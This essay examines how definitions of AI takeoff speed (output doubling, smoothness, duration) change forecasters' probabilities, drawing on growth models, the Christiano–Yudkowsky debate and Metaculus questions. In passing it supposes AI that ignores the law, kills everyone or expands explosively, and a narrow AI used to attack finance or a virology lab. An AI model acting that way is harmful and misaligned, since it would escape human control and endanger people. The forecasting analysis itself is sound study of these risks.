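This is a sound objection to using output as a measure of capability. But weak growth isn't evidence for a fast takeoff either. In the future Dourado describes, output never doubles within one year, so there is no takeoff on Christiano's test. There would be a fast takeoff only if something later overcame the obstacles suddenly, such as a change in the law or an AI that ignores the law. Dourado predicts neither, whereas Yudkowsky expects an AI that ignores the law.

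### What recent growth models find

Economists have tried to estimate how much bottlenecks matter. The most relevant recent attempt, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), treats the economy as a set of tasks that all have to get done. Jones and Tonetti call the scarcest tasks "weak links" because having more of everything else can't fully make up for them. The elasticity of substitution measures how far it can. They use a value of 0.3, and at any value below 1, output stays limited even when machines perform some tasks infinitely well.

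They calculate the gain from performing a set of tasks infinitely well while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The last column below, calculated with the same formula, shows how much of the economy AI would have to take over before output doubled.

| Elasticity | Gain from automating software (2% of GDP) | Gain from automating all cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Share of GDP that AI must take over to double output |
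|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 21% |

At the preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinitely good automation of all cognitive work raises output by only about 18%, and AI must take over about 80% of the economy to double output. The calculation probably understates the gains, because it doesn't let displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. It also holds everything else fixed, including the pace of invention.

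Christiano and Jones both appeal to complementarity but draw different conclusions from it. Christiano expects AI to make people more productive early on, which spreads growth over more years and makes a slow takeoff more likely. With an elasticity as low as Jones and Tonetti's, much of the benefit comes at the end, when AI can do the last tasks. If AI took decades to automate the first 60% of the economy and months to automate the rest, output could double within one year without first having doubled over four years. Bottlenecks would then have made the takeoff fast under the output definition, because they kept AI's earlier progress from raising output much until the end.

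Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation and invention speed each other up in two possible futures. In one, machines in the private business sector keep improving at their historical pace, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

In the first future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. The possibility that machines will never do some tasks makes almost no difference for the next 75 years. In the second future, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060 if machines eventually do every task. Infinite output isn't physically possible, so this means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

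These are futures for the United States, but if world output followed the same paths, the first would have no takeoff for at least the next half-century. The second, the most explosive in the paper on bottlenecks, would very probably be a slow, or soft, takeoff under Christiano's test, because growth would climb over decades and leave ample time for a four-year doubling. This result follows largely from basing the simulation's rate of automation on the past, which leaves out the possibility of AI that learns to do most human work within a year or two.

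The historical evidence behind these numbers is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

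Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, treats Jones's paper as a good illustration of a wider disagreement. Many AI researchers expect large economic effects within years, while economists take bottlenecks seriously and so expect small ones. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) says that Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. It predicts that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then. Life in 2040 would be very different under these two forecasts, but both describe a gradual acceleration and are compatible with a slow takeoff.

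*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, starts from computing power instead of past automation. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these let AI automate more tasks, and automation raises output, which pays for more investment. As in Davidson's model, the speed of automation depends mainly on how much more computing power full automation requires than partial automation. Users can change that amount, how strongly tasks depend on one another, and how much it costs to build computers quickly.

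The model produces a path for world output, so anyone can apply Christiano's test to a simulation. But the result depends on the user's choices and on several simplifications. *GATE* leaves out regulation and shortages of data, and doesn't separate physical from mental tasks, all of which could make growth look too fast. It also leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which Epoch says could make growth look too slow. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize everyone's consumption, so the model can't represent companies racing one another or hiding their best systems.

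Other models show how much growth depends on the last tasks to be automated. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that automation driven by data can produce runaway growth if firms also accumulate robots and computers, and if the productivity of this capital rises even weakly with output. More output then makes capital more productive, which makes output grow faster, until it becomes infinite in finite time. The result assumes that all tasks are alike, which largely excludes the possibility that one task is especially hard to automate.

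*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes the opposite assumption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than abstract reasoning. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people remain necessary however much computing power there is. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model between these extremes, in which bottlenecks exist but runaway growth is still possible if automation advances fast enough. Economic theory allows all of these outcomes, so the disagreement is about how quickly AI can learn the hardest tasks, which is mainly a question about AI rather than economics.

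Bottlenecks could also slow AI capability itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that if the share of AI research tasks only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks come to determine the overall pace. To sustain an acceleration, AI systems also have to become cheaper to run as well as better, because otherwise the number of artificial researchers stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that data or computing power for experiments could be the limiting input, depending on how far researchers can substitute other inputs.

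If the same bottlenecks hold back research and the wider economy, capability and output may rise slowly together, and the two definitions will mostly match. They will match less if AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. That seems plausible, since much AI research happens on computers, inside companies that want to automate it, while housing and medicine need physical work and official permission.

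AI could be dangerous even if growth stayed weak. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner even as they delay the benefits. AI may need to break only one link in the economy to cause a disaster, whereas it has to strengthen almost all of them to raise growth dramatically. An AI that was superhuman at software and ordinary at everything else would add little to output, but someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

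## How the choice of definition changes forecasters' probabilities

Forecasters often give a probability of soft takeoff without saying which definition they have in mind. Their odds are then hard to compare, even when they are replying to one another. This happened in late 2021, in the comments on a discussion of AI progress between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. A reader set out the odds that two people had given and asked how Yudkowsky's position would look in the same terms:

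| Forecaster | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 70% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 30% | 70% |

### Two forecasters, two definitions

The table's probabilities for a fast takeoff, 30% from Christiano and 70% from Kokotajlo, rest on different definitions. Christiano used the output definition. Kokotajlo later added a note saying he had used "the intuitive definition of takeoff speeds", and pointed readers to his own views on how to define the term. He wrote that his probability of a fast takeoff on the output definition would be more like 85%.

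Under one shared definition, the probabilities of a fast takeoff are 30% and 85%, a gap of 55 points. The confusion over words had hidden part of this disagreement, rather than exaggerating it as people usually expect. The correction from 70% to 85% is also larger than it looks, because it raises the odds from a little over 2 to 1 to nearly 6 to 1.

Christiano gave no figure for Kokotajlo's intuitive definition, so the same comparison isn't possible there. His closest estimate was a 10–20% chance of "the kind of crazier world Eliezer imagines". Kokotajlo's 70% is 50 to 60 points higher, but the two numbers probably don't describe the same event. Kokotajlo cared most about whether people would have warning and time to respond, so he might call a takeoff fast even if AI improved without any sudden jump.

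### Bensinger's list of conditions

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered the reader's question on Yudkowsky's behalf. He predicted that Yudkowsky would put the four-year pattern at far less than 30%, because it is "so conjunctive". By this he meant that many separate things all have to happen. World output has to double within a single year at some point, and it has to complete a four-year doubling before then. Bensinger thought this required several further things:

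- It is technically possible to build AI that can drive such growth before the world ends.
- That AI doesn't speed up research so much that superintelligence follows in under four years.
- Superintelligence doesn't arrive within those four years by some other route.
- Researchers choose to develop the weaker AI first, which may take foresight and risky bets.
- People put it to work across many parts of the economy.
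- Regulators let them.

He added that the first groups to have the technology might prefer to use it for basic research or to prepare for more powerful AI, instead of trying to transform the economy.

A list like this can lower a probability quickly. Suppose each of seven conditions is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all seven hold is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If each is 90% likely, the chance is 48%, and if each is 70% likely, it is 8%. The combined probability depends much more on the individual probabilities, which Bensinger didn't estimate, than on the number of items in the list.

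The conditions also overlap. If weaker AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, investors will want to fund it, businesses will want to use it, and governments will have a strong reason to allow it. Someone who agrees with Christiano about the value of weaker AI may therefore treat three or four of Bensinger's conditions as nearly one, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky will think that each could easily fail even if the others hold.

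Christiano raised a more general difficulty in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). He wrote that people arguing about whether a possible future is plausible often end up arguing about whether some feature of it is likely, although everyone agrees that every particular future is unlikely. Yudkowsky may find the feature improbable because it breaks a regularity he believes in, while the other person sees the future as one of many, implausible only in its concrete details.

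A sudden jump depends on an equally long list of conditions: no weaker system earns much money beforehand, no competitor is close behind, the decisive improvement comes within one project, and nobody stops it. So Bensinger's argument is a good reason not to be very confident in the four-year pattern, but it gives much less reason to expect any particular alternative.

The argument won support in the thread. Yudkowsky himself appears to have replied "Affirmed", and Kokotajlo cited Bensinger's reasons for his own 85%. The reader who had drawn up the table then revised their guess of Yudkowsky's probabilities to 5% soft, 80% hard and 15% "something else". Yudkowsky's apparent endorsement was of the reasoning, not the reader's numbers, and Bensinger had warned that he was probably getting many of the details wrong.

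### What the rest of the probability covers

A forecaster who gives the four-year pattern a 5% chance may give a sudden jump in AI's abilities less than 95%, because the pattern can also fail without a jump. AI could improve smoothly but reach superintelligence in three years, before output had time to double. It could also improve gradually for decades while regulators kept it out of most industries, so that output never doubled within one year. Each of these futures breaks one of Bensinger's conditions.

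Christiano said he also put roughly 10–20% on other strange possibilities, including that growth would never become explosive and that a single power would halt it early. Neither counts as a slow or a fast takeoff, because output never doubles within one year.

If Christiano meant 10–20% for each of these two possibilities, they total 20–40%. Fast takeoff has another 30%, which leaves only 30–50% for slow takeoff. The 70% in the reader's table seems to be 100 minus 30, and it probably overstates his confidence in the pattern he had predicted.

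### How to count extinction

The hardest case to classify is the one Yudkowsky mainly expected, in which AI kills everyone while economic growth is still ordinary, because there would be no output statistics afterwards. How forecasters count this case can change their probability more than any other choice in the definition.

Suppose a forecaster believes four things about the future:

- There is a 10% chance that output doubles over four years and later doubles within one year.
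- There is a 20% chance that output doubles within one year without an earlier four-year doubling, and people survive to measure it.
- There is a 50% chance that AI kills everyone before either doubling and then expands at enormous speed.
- There is a 20% chance that people survive and output never doubles within one year.

The probability of a fast takeoff then depends on the rule:

| What counts as fast | Probability of fast takeoff |
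|---|---|
| Every future without the four-year pattern | 90% |
| A one-year doubling first, including what AI produces after killing everyone | 70% |
| A one-year doubling first, after setting aside extinction and futures with no such doubling | 67% |
| A one-year doubling first, with people alive to measure it | 20% |

The third figure is 20 ÷ (10 + 20) because it leaves out the last two futures. A journalist could report that this forecaster is almost certain of a fast takeoff or thinks it fairly unlikely, and could defend either description.

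The clearest solution is to list extinction before a doubling as a separate outcome in the forecast. Counting it as fast takeoff fits Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that consumes the solar system within days, but an AI-designed disease could also kill everyone after ten years of gradual progress. Calling that a fast takeoff would confuse how dangerous AI is with how quickly it develops. The problem doesn't arise if the disaster comes after a completed four-year doubling, because output has already followed the slow pattern.

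Bets have the same problem, since nobody could collect after human extinction. A later commenter who was willing to bet at 2 to 1 against Christiano's central predictions admitted that the details would probably be hard to work out for this reason. Traders also have little reason to bet on an outcome that would make money useless, so a prediction market could understate the chance of a fast takeoff.

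### Christiano's changing figures

Christiano later said that he had put fast takeoff at 30% when he wrote his 2018 essay. He gave about the same figure in late 2021, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports it as roughly one in three. In 2021 he was replying to a reader who found him too confident that AI progress would be smooth, and he asked whether 30% for fast takeoff and 10–20% for Yudkowsky's kind of world really showed high confidence. He explained that the future could go in many strange ways, and he couldn't see how to avoid giving each one a low probability.

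Both numbers had changed by the time he replied to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, some time after the 2021 exchange. He now gave a 40–50% chance of fast takeoff on the output definition. His probability for scenarios like the "teleportation" that Bensinger had discussed, where a powerful capability appears suddenly, had kept falling and was below 10%, though he said this depended on exactly how one defined them. The table subtracts the second figure from the first, which assumes that every such jump would produce a fast takeoff.

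| Date | Fast on the output definition | Sudden jump | Fast without a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | About 30% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Later reply | 40–50% | Under 10% | Over 30% |

Christiano moved further from Yudkowsky on the question that divided them, whether AI would jump past everything before it, although the first column of percentages alone suggests that he moved closer. Such a jump accounted for between a third and two thirds of his probability of fast takeoff in 2021, and less than a quarter in the later reply.

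Christiano said that almost all of his probability of fast takeoff was now on futures close to the boundary between fast and slow. He thought AI's economic output was already growing more than threefold a year, which is fast in his toy model, but he expected complementarity and other effects to slow down takeoff. When a forecaster expects an outcome near the boundary, a small change in the definition can greatly change the probability of fast takeoff.

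Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance of a fast takeoff, and 20 of those 45 percentage points are for futures in which output rises by 80–100% in the best four years before the one-year doubling. If a slow takeoff required only an 80% rise, the chance of a fast one would fall to 25%, even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI hadn't changed. People living through an 80% rise would also find it hard to see why their takeoff was grouped with Yudkowsky's scenario instead of with a future where output had doubled.

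### When the same evidence moves one figure and leaves the other

Another measure of takeoff is how much AI earns a year before growth becomes explosive. In 2023 a defender of slow takeoff used this measure to argue that the fast view was already becoming less plausible. On the slow view, AI would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before it could double world output annually. On the fast view it would earn less, and the writer assumed that the final figure was equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion.

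The writer guessed that general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year. Revenue would then have passed through two of the six ranges, and the fast view could be right only in the other four. The evidence therefore favours slow takeoff by 6 to 4, or a factor of 1.5. Someone who began with a 30% chance of fast takeoff should cut it to about 22%. If revenue reached $100 billion, it would have passed through four ranges, and the chance would fall to about 13%.

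One critic replied that his belief in fast takeoff implied nothing about the revenue of language models, because he didn't regard them as early versions of AGI. He compared expecting such a prediction to blaming the law of conservation of energy for failing to predict how quickly a radioactive element decays. He would instead estimate revenue from the size of the markets the models could serve. He defined fast takeoff as less than two years between it being widely known how AGI could work and the singularity, but said he didn't know the standard definitions and wasn't sure this counted as "fast".

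The writer answered that anyone who makes a claim about takeoff speed is also claiming that weaker systems won't transform the world first, so a large enough effect from those systems has to count against fast takeoff. That is right if fast takeoff means that AI has little effect before explosive growth, but it doesn't follow on the critic's definition. Language models could earn trillions of dollars before anyone worked out how to build AGI, and the critic's two years would begin only once someone had. Those earnings could therefore be strong evidence against fast takeoff in the first sense but almost no evidence against it in the critic's sense.

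The critic's objection to the assumption about the six ranges was stronger. He thought it had long been obvious that ordinary software could earn at least $1 billion, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry. Reaching an amount that both sides expected shouldn't change anyone's odds by much. The writer disagreed that such earnings had been obvious, citing tasks such as writing useful code and handling conversations with customers.

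### Shorter timelines make "fast" more likely

Under the output definition, the chance of a fast takeoff also depends on when powerful AI arrives. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that if human-level AI came in 2030, Christiano's view would imply that the world economy should double from 2025 through 2028 and again in 2029. In that case, he argued, growth should probably have been speeding up by 2021, but he saw no sign of that.

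Kokotajlo concluded that slow takeoff was in tension with timelines of less than ten years. He believed Christiano agreed, and recalled him saying in conversation that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff. As Kokotajlo described it, Cotra and Christiano mostly took this tension as a reason to doubt short timelines, while he mostly took it as a reason to doubt slow takeoff, though each side did a little of both.

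A difference over timelines can look like a difference over takeoff. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast takeoff is 90% likely if transformative AI arrives within eight years, and 30% likely if it arrives later. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it arrives within eight years, her overall probability of fast takeoff is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. Then new systems impress her, and she raises the chance of early arrival to 60%. Her probability of fast takeoff rises to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, although she still thinks fast takeoff is 90% likely if AI arrives early and 30% likely if it arrives late.

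Even smooth progress can produce this effect. In Christiano's toy model, suppose AI starts by producing $10 billion a year in a $100 trillion economy, and its output multiplies by the same factor every year. For the first one-year doubling of world output to begin in ten years, the factor has to be about 2.6, and takeoff is slow. For it to begin in five years, the factor has to be about 5, and takeoff is fast. The classification changes when the doubling begins a little over eight years from now, because AI has to grow faster to reach the same size sooner.

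After OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, one forecaster wrote that recent progress made fast takeoff on Christiano's definition look more likely, because it made timelines look shorter. If superintelligence was only a few years away, weaker systems had little time to spread through the economy and double its output. In another discussion, the commenter who would bet against Christiano at 2 to 1 said that progress had been mildly smoother than expected, but still thought AI would probably not transform the economy until it was extremely powerful.

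*Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that gradual progress brings AGI sooner. If so, AGI that arrives early is some evidence that progress was gradual, at least if people already agree on how difficult it was to build. But early arrival also leaves less time for a four-year doubling of output. News of early AGI could therefore reasonably lead a forecaster to raise the odds of a soft takeoff under the smoothness definition and lower them under the output definition.

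### One set of beliefs, two answers

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Arnold complains that people have wasted a great deal of time arguing past one another over the words "slow" and "fast". Asking for a single probability makes this worse because each person has to compress several beliefs into one number and can avoid checking whether those beliefs are consistent. A participant in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* gave the example that he might guess whether a random number is odd and separately guess whether it is divisible by three, but nothing guarantees that the guesses are consistent until he considers both properties together.

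Forecasters can do the same check for takeoff by giving a probability to each combination. In this invented example, Ana and Ben agree that output will eventually double within one year, and they agree on every number in the table:

| | Four-year doubling comes first | No four-year doubling first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves smoothly | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| AI makes a large jump | 5% | 20% | 25% |
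| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Someone asks Ana and Ben for the probability of a soft takeoff. Ana says 75%, using the smoothness definition, and Ben says 40%, using the output definition. They appear to disagree by 35 points, but the gap comes from their definitions, so they might argue about the history of technology without finding any actual disagreement.

If Ana and Ben learn that there will be no jump, her probability rises to 100%. His rises only to 35 ÷ 75, or about 47%, because most of the smooth futures in the table lack a four-year doubling. Ana might think Ben is stubborn, but both have updated correctly.

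A third forecaster, Carla, also uses the smoothness definition and gives soft takeoff a 40% chance. Ben reports the same number, but he thinks there is a 25% chance of a large jump, while Carla thinks there is a 60% chance. They could easily miss this disagreement if they compared only their probabilities of soft takeoff.

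## What forecasting platforms and surveys ask about takeoff

Ana, Ben and Carla would have had less trouble if they had agreed on a written question before answering it, which is how forecasting platforms work. On Metaculus, anyone can give a probability that a stated event will happen. The site combines these probabilities into a community forecast and scores each forecaster once the outcome is clear.

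Metaculus users have been forecasting Christiano's four-year test since March 2018. The question's title, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), copies his wording exactly. The community forecast was 57% in April 2025 and unchanged that October, with 222 forecasters.

This looks like a 57% chance of a slow takeoff under the output definition, but the meaning of that figure depends on how the site would score the question if world output never doubles quickly.

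### What the 57% means

The question has a scheduled resolution date of 1 January 2050. Its title doesn't say what happens if output has completed neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling by then. There are three plausible rules:

| If neither doubling happens by 2050, the question | What 57% would mean |
|---|---|
| Resolves "no" | The chance that a slow takeoff happens by 2050 |
| Becomes void, with no score for anyone | The chance that takeoff is slow, given that one of the doublings happens by 2050 |
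| Stays open | The chance that a slow takeoff ever happens |

A second question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (Kiely, 2020), helps to test these readings. Kiely asks only whether such an interval will occur before 2050. In October 2025, the community forecast was 43%, from 92 forecasters.

Every slow takeoff by 2050 would also give a "yes" on Kiely's question, because it includes a four-year doubling. Under the first rule, nobody can consistently give 57% to slow takeoff and 43% to Kiely's question. If these were prices in a betting market, a trader could sell a $1 ticket on slow takeoff for 57 cents and buy a $1 ticket on any four-year doubling for 43 cents. The second ticket pays whenever the first does, so the trader would make at least 14 cents.

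If the question becomes void, the figures are consistent. A fast takeoff would normally give a "yes" on Kiely's question too, because a one-year doubling usually falls within a four-year one. His 43% therefore covers both kinds of takeoff. If 57% of that is slow, the chances by 2050 are about 25% for a slow takeoff, 18% for a fast one and 57% for neither. (It is a coincidence that 57% appears twice.)

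The figures are also consistent if the question stays open, because many of the slow takeoffs could come after 2050. The title somewhat supports this reading because, unlike Kiely's, it has no deadline. But the percentages can't show which rule applies, because different groups of people answered the two questions and a crowd can easily give inconsistent answers.

Whichever rule applies, the 57% is a poor estimate of the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050. Going by the answers to Kiely's question, that chance is at most 43%, and lower if a fast takeoff is possible.

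Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) covers Christiano's companion claim, with a community forecast of 61% from only 45 forecasters. This doesn't conflict with Kiely's 43% under any of the three rules. An eight-year doubling requires less than half the growth rate of a four-year doubling, so it could reasonably be much more likely by 2050.

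Changes in the forecasts are also hard to interpret. In December 2024 the forecast on Kiely's question was 34%, with a displayed range of 5% to 50%. By October 2025 it had risen to 43%, although only one more person had joined, so some of the earlier forecasters had presumably changed their minds. The forecast for Christiano's test didn't move, even though nearer dates for powerful AI should make a slow takeoff less likely under his definition. Forecasters may have had other reasons to expect a slow takeoff, or few of them may have looked at the question recently.

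### What forecasts of output levels leave out

Other questions are about the size of the world economy in a particular year. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) is $348 trillion in 2020 dollars. If output was about $85 trillion in 2020, reaching that figure would require average growth of about 5.4% a year.

If output grows at a steady 5.4% a year, it takes 13 years to double, and there is no takeoff by Christiano's test. But output could also grow by 3% a year until 2043 and then double in four years, ending at about $336 trillion. A forecast for a single year doesn't show whether to expect a long period of good growth or the start of a slow takeoff.

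These forecasts are also inconsistent. On the 2047 question, forecasters give a 25% chance that output will exceed $1,115 trillion in that year. On Metaculus' *When will Gross World Product exceed 1 quadrillion USD?*, forecasters also give a 25% chance that output will pass $1,000 trillion before September 2056. The second threshold is lower and the deadline is nine years later, so the probability should be higher. If the second question doesn't adjust for inflation, the conflict is worse, because rising prices would help output reach the threshold sooner.

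Only 52 people answered the first of these questions and 38 the second, and their forecasts won't be scored for decades, so it would be unwise to read much into differences of a few points.

### Growth before and after human-level AI

Barnett's Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) connects growth to AI directly. Forecasters estimate the chance that world output will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI. In October 2025 the community forecast, a median, was 58%, from 174 people. About a year earlier it was 57%, but the average of the individual forecasts was 52%, which suggests that some forecasters thought the chance was very small.

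Barnett used the same 30% threshold for "no takeoff" in his catalogue. His question is therefore a good test of whether AI will cause extraordinary growth, but not of whether that growth will arrive gradually. The answer would be "yes" if output doubled in the first year after human-level AI, and also if growth climbed steadily for 15 years before reaching 30%.

The remaining 42% covers futures in which human-level AI exists for 15 years without any year of 30% growth, so it doesn't represent fast takeoff either. Regulation and bottlenecks might keep growth low throughout, or the rapid growth might have come before human-level AI and already ended.

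Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) asks forecasters how long before or after AGI the first year will come in which world output is 25% higher than in every previous year. In October 2025 the median was 3.4 years, and the middle half of the forecast ran from −1.6 to 13.7 years.

The title is unclear about what positive and negative answers mean. A positive answer is probably the number of years after AGI that growth reaches 25%, and a negative answer probably puts growth before AGI, although the title literally means the reverse. Metaculus forecasters seem to expect extraordinary growth to follow powerful AI, since elsewhere they gave median dates of May 2042 for transformative AI and January 2055 for the first year of 30% growth.

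On that reading, a negative answer means output grows by 25% in a year before AGI exists. This would strongly support Christiano's central claim that AI weaker than AGI will already transform the world, at least if AI causes the growth. The community puts the probability of this order of events at more than a quarter.

Even so, the gap doesn't determine whether takeoff is slow under the output definition. The table shows two invented futures in which growth first reaches 25% in the fourth year after AGI and output first doubles within one year later on:

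| Year after AGI | Growth, first future | Growth, second future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% |
| 2 | 13% | 3% |
| 3 | 19% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 35% | 110% |
| 6 | 55% | – |
| 7 | 110% | – |

In the first future, output more than doubles between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, so takeoff is slow. In the second, output grows by only 37% over the four years before it doubles in a single year, so takeoff is fast. The correct answer to the Metaculus question is about four years in both futures.

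### Doubling output or doubling growth

In November 2020, LessWrong published a collection of questions about AGI for its readers to answer. One was presented as essentially Christiano's test, but it referred to intervals in which "world GDP growth doubles", while his definition refers to doublings of world GDP itself.

Doubling the growth rate is very different from doubling output. If growth rises from 3% to 6% a year, the growth rate has doubled, but output grows only 26% in four years and takes about 12 years to double.

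The one-year part of the test is also flawed, because growth can double within a year when the world recovers from an ordinary recession, for example from 1.5% to 3%. If the test is read literally, such a recovery could produce the answer meant to indicate a fast takeoff, even if it had nothing to do with AI.

A reader pointed out the mistake. The collection's compiler agreed and added corrected questions, but left the old ones in place because people had already answered them. Another question in the collection gave a jump from current growth rates to "doubling within a year" as an example of a fast takeoff, so some readers may have answered the question the compiler intended. We can't tell from their forecasts which version they had in mind.

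The same reader suspected that the next doubling of world output would most likely follow a severe war or depression. Correcting the wording doesn't solve this problem, because a recovery can double output just as growth can.

Readers of the collection could also estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe in a slow takeoff and in a fast one. One respondent noticed that these answers should be consistent with their overall estimate of the risk. They calculated the fast-takeoff risk from their other answers and got 47.6%, compared with their intuitive estimate of 41%.

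This is a useful check, but the calculation assumes that every takeoff is either slow or fast. Another respondent expected AI to kill everyone before output had time to grow that quickly, which fits neither case. Suppose a forecaster holds these beliefs:

| Future | Chance | Risk of catastrophe in it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 50% | 10% |
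| Neither | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | | 42% |

If she uses the two-way calculation, she counts the whole 60% outside slow takeoff as fast takeoff and gets 8% + 30% = 38%. She could then conclude that her beliefs are inconsistent, even though the problem is that the calculation leaves out a third possible future.

### Surveys that track capability

Designers of expert surveys face the same choice between capability and output. AI Impacts describes takeoff as AI going "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", and notes that the criteria for whether it has happened are generally ambiguous. Survey designers have to replace "influence" with something respondents can estimate.

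AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers include questions about the period after human-level machine intelligence. The answers can provide evidence about takeoff under the duration definition. Suppose a researcher gives a 15% chance that AI will be far better than people within two years of reaching human level, and a 70% chance that it will be within thirty years. Her answers imply a 55% chance of a transition lasting between two and thirty years, and a 30% chance of a longer one or none at all.

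Her answers don't show whether she expects smooth progress or what she expects to happen to output. They also depend on what she means by "human level", so a colleague who expects the same future may answer differently.

METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, split the problem into two conditional questions. In the first, forecasters estimate the chance that the rate of AI progress more than triples if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. At triple the rate, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

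The second question is about how this acceleration, if it happens, would affect society. Examples include world energy use halving or doubling within one year and a greater likelihood of catastrophe. Because the questions are separate, a forecaster can predict much faster AI progress without also predicting a sudden change outside AI companies.

If the answer to the first question is "yes", takeoff could still be soft under the smoothness definition. If the pace of progress triples, each year brings two more years of progress than the old trend would predict, well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. But the transition would take a third as long, so an advance that would have taken six years at the old pace would take two.

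Energy use is an imperfect substitute for output in the second question. A boom in software or scientific research could make the world much richer without doubling its energy use. If energy use halved in a year, the most likely cause would be an economic collapse. The question is better for detecting extreme effects than for determining whether takeoff was slow by Christiano's test.

### Surveys that track growth

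The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the predictions of experts and experienced forecasters, has panels that forecast economic growth. These forecasts are directly relevant to the output definition of soft takeoff and help show whether specialists expect AI to change the economy much.

Growth forecasts can be badly misleading about takeoff, however, if a survey combines them one year at a time. Suppose every member of a panel is certain that output will double in a single year between 2041 and 2060, and that growth will be 3% in every other year. They all expect a fast takeoff but have no idea when it will come, so each member gives every one of those twenty years a 5% chance.

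The median forecast will be 3% growth in every year, because output is unlikely to double in any particular year. A plot of these medians will show no takeoff. If the survey instead reports each member's average expectation, the figure for every year will be 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 8%. That looks like twenty years of strong, steady growth, which nobody on the panel expects.

A survey can avoid this by asking each expert to describe several complete paths for world output and give each a probability. The researchers can then apply the four-year test to each path before combining the answers. This would be more tedious for experts than naming a growth rate for 2050, but the panel in the example would correctly report a 100% chance of a fast takeoff.

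## Has a soft takeoff begun? The same record read under each definition

People disagree about whether takeoff has already started and how fast it will be. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, a commentator who posts as Teortaxes quoted Christiano's four-year test, called it the definition of slow takeoff, and added, "We're in the early stages of it." But Kokotajlo thought o3 made a fast takeoff by that test more likely, because he took it as a sign of shorter timelines.

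Another participant thought the world was close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. They used the market value of the chip maker Nvidia as a very loose proxy for the wealth AI creates, and estimated that takeoff would be slow if this value kept doubling or tripling each year and fast if it quadrupled. They admitted the proxy was wrong, and suspected that a truly fast takeoff would be over before anyone had collected the statistics.

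Commenters had a similar argument in 2025 under some notes by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. One asked what the previous eight years could have taught anyone about takeoff speed. World output hadn't doubled in four years, let alone one, so takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't started and there had been little chance to see whether it would be slow. Another replied that takeoff had begun, but under conditions nobody had modelled, with AI already better than most people in some areas and speeding up programming and mathematics, but not yet AGI.

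The first commenter answered that Christiano had expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. Since that transformation clearly hadn't happened yet, the commenter argued, anyone who thought takeoff was already under way, or that powerful AI was close, should expect what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The commenter held neither view. This is a good point, but the conclusion depends on the definition. An early start makes takeoff longer, and therefore softer under the duration definition, while rapid progress towards superintelligence during ordinary growth suggests a fast takeoff under the output definition.

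### World output

World output shows no sign of takeoff. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) forecast that output would grow by 3.1% in 2026. The IMF gave the same figure in October, after growth of 3.5% in 2025, and forecast 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At these rates, output would take at least twenty years to double.

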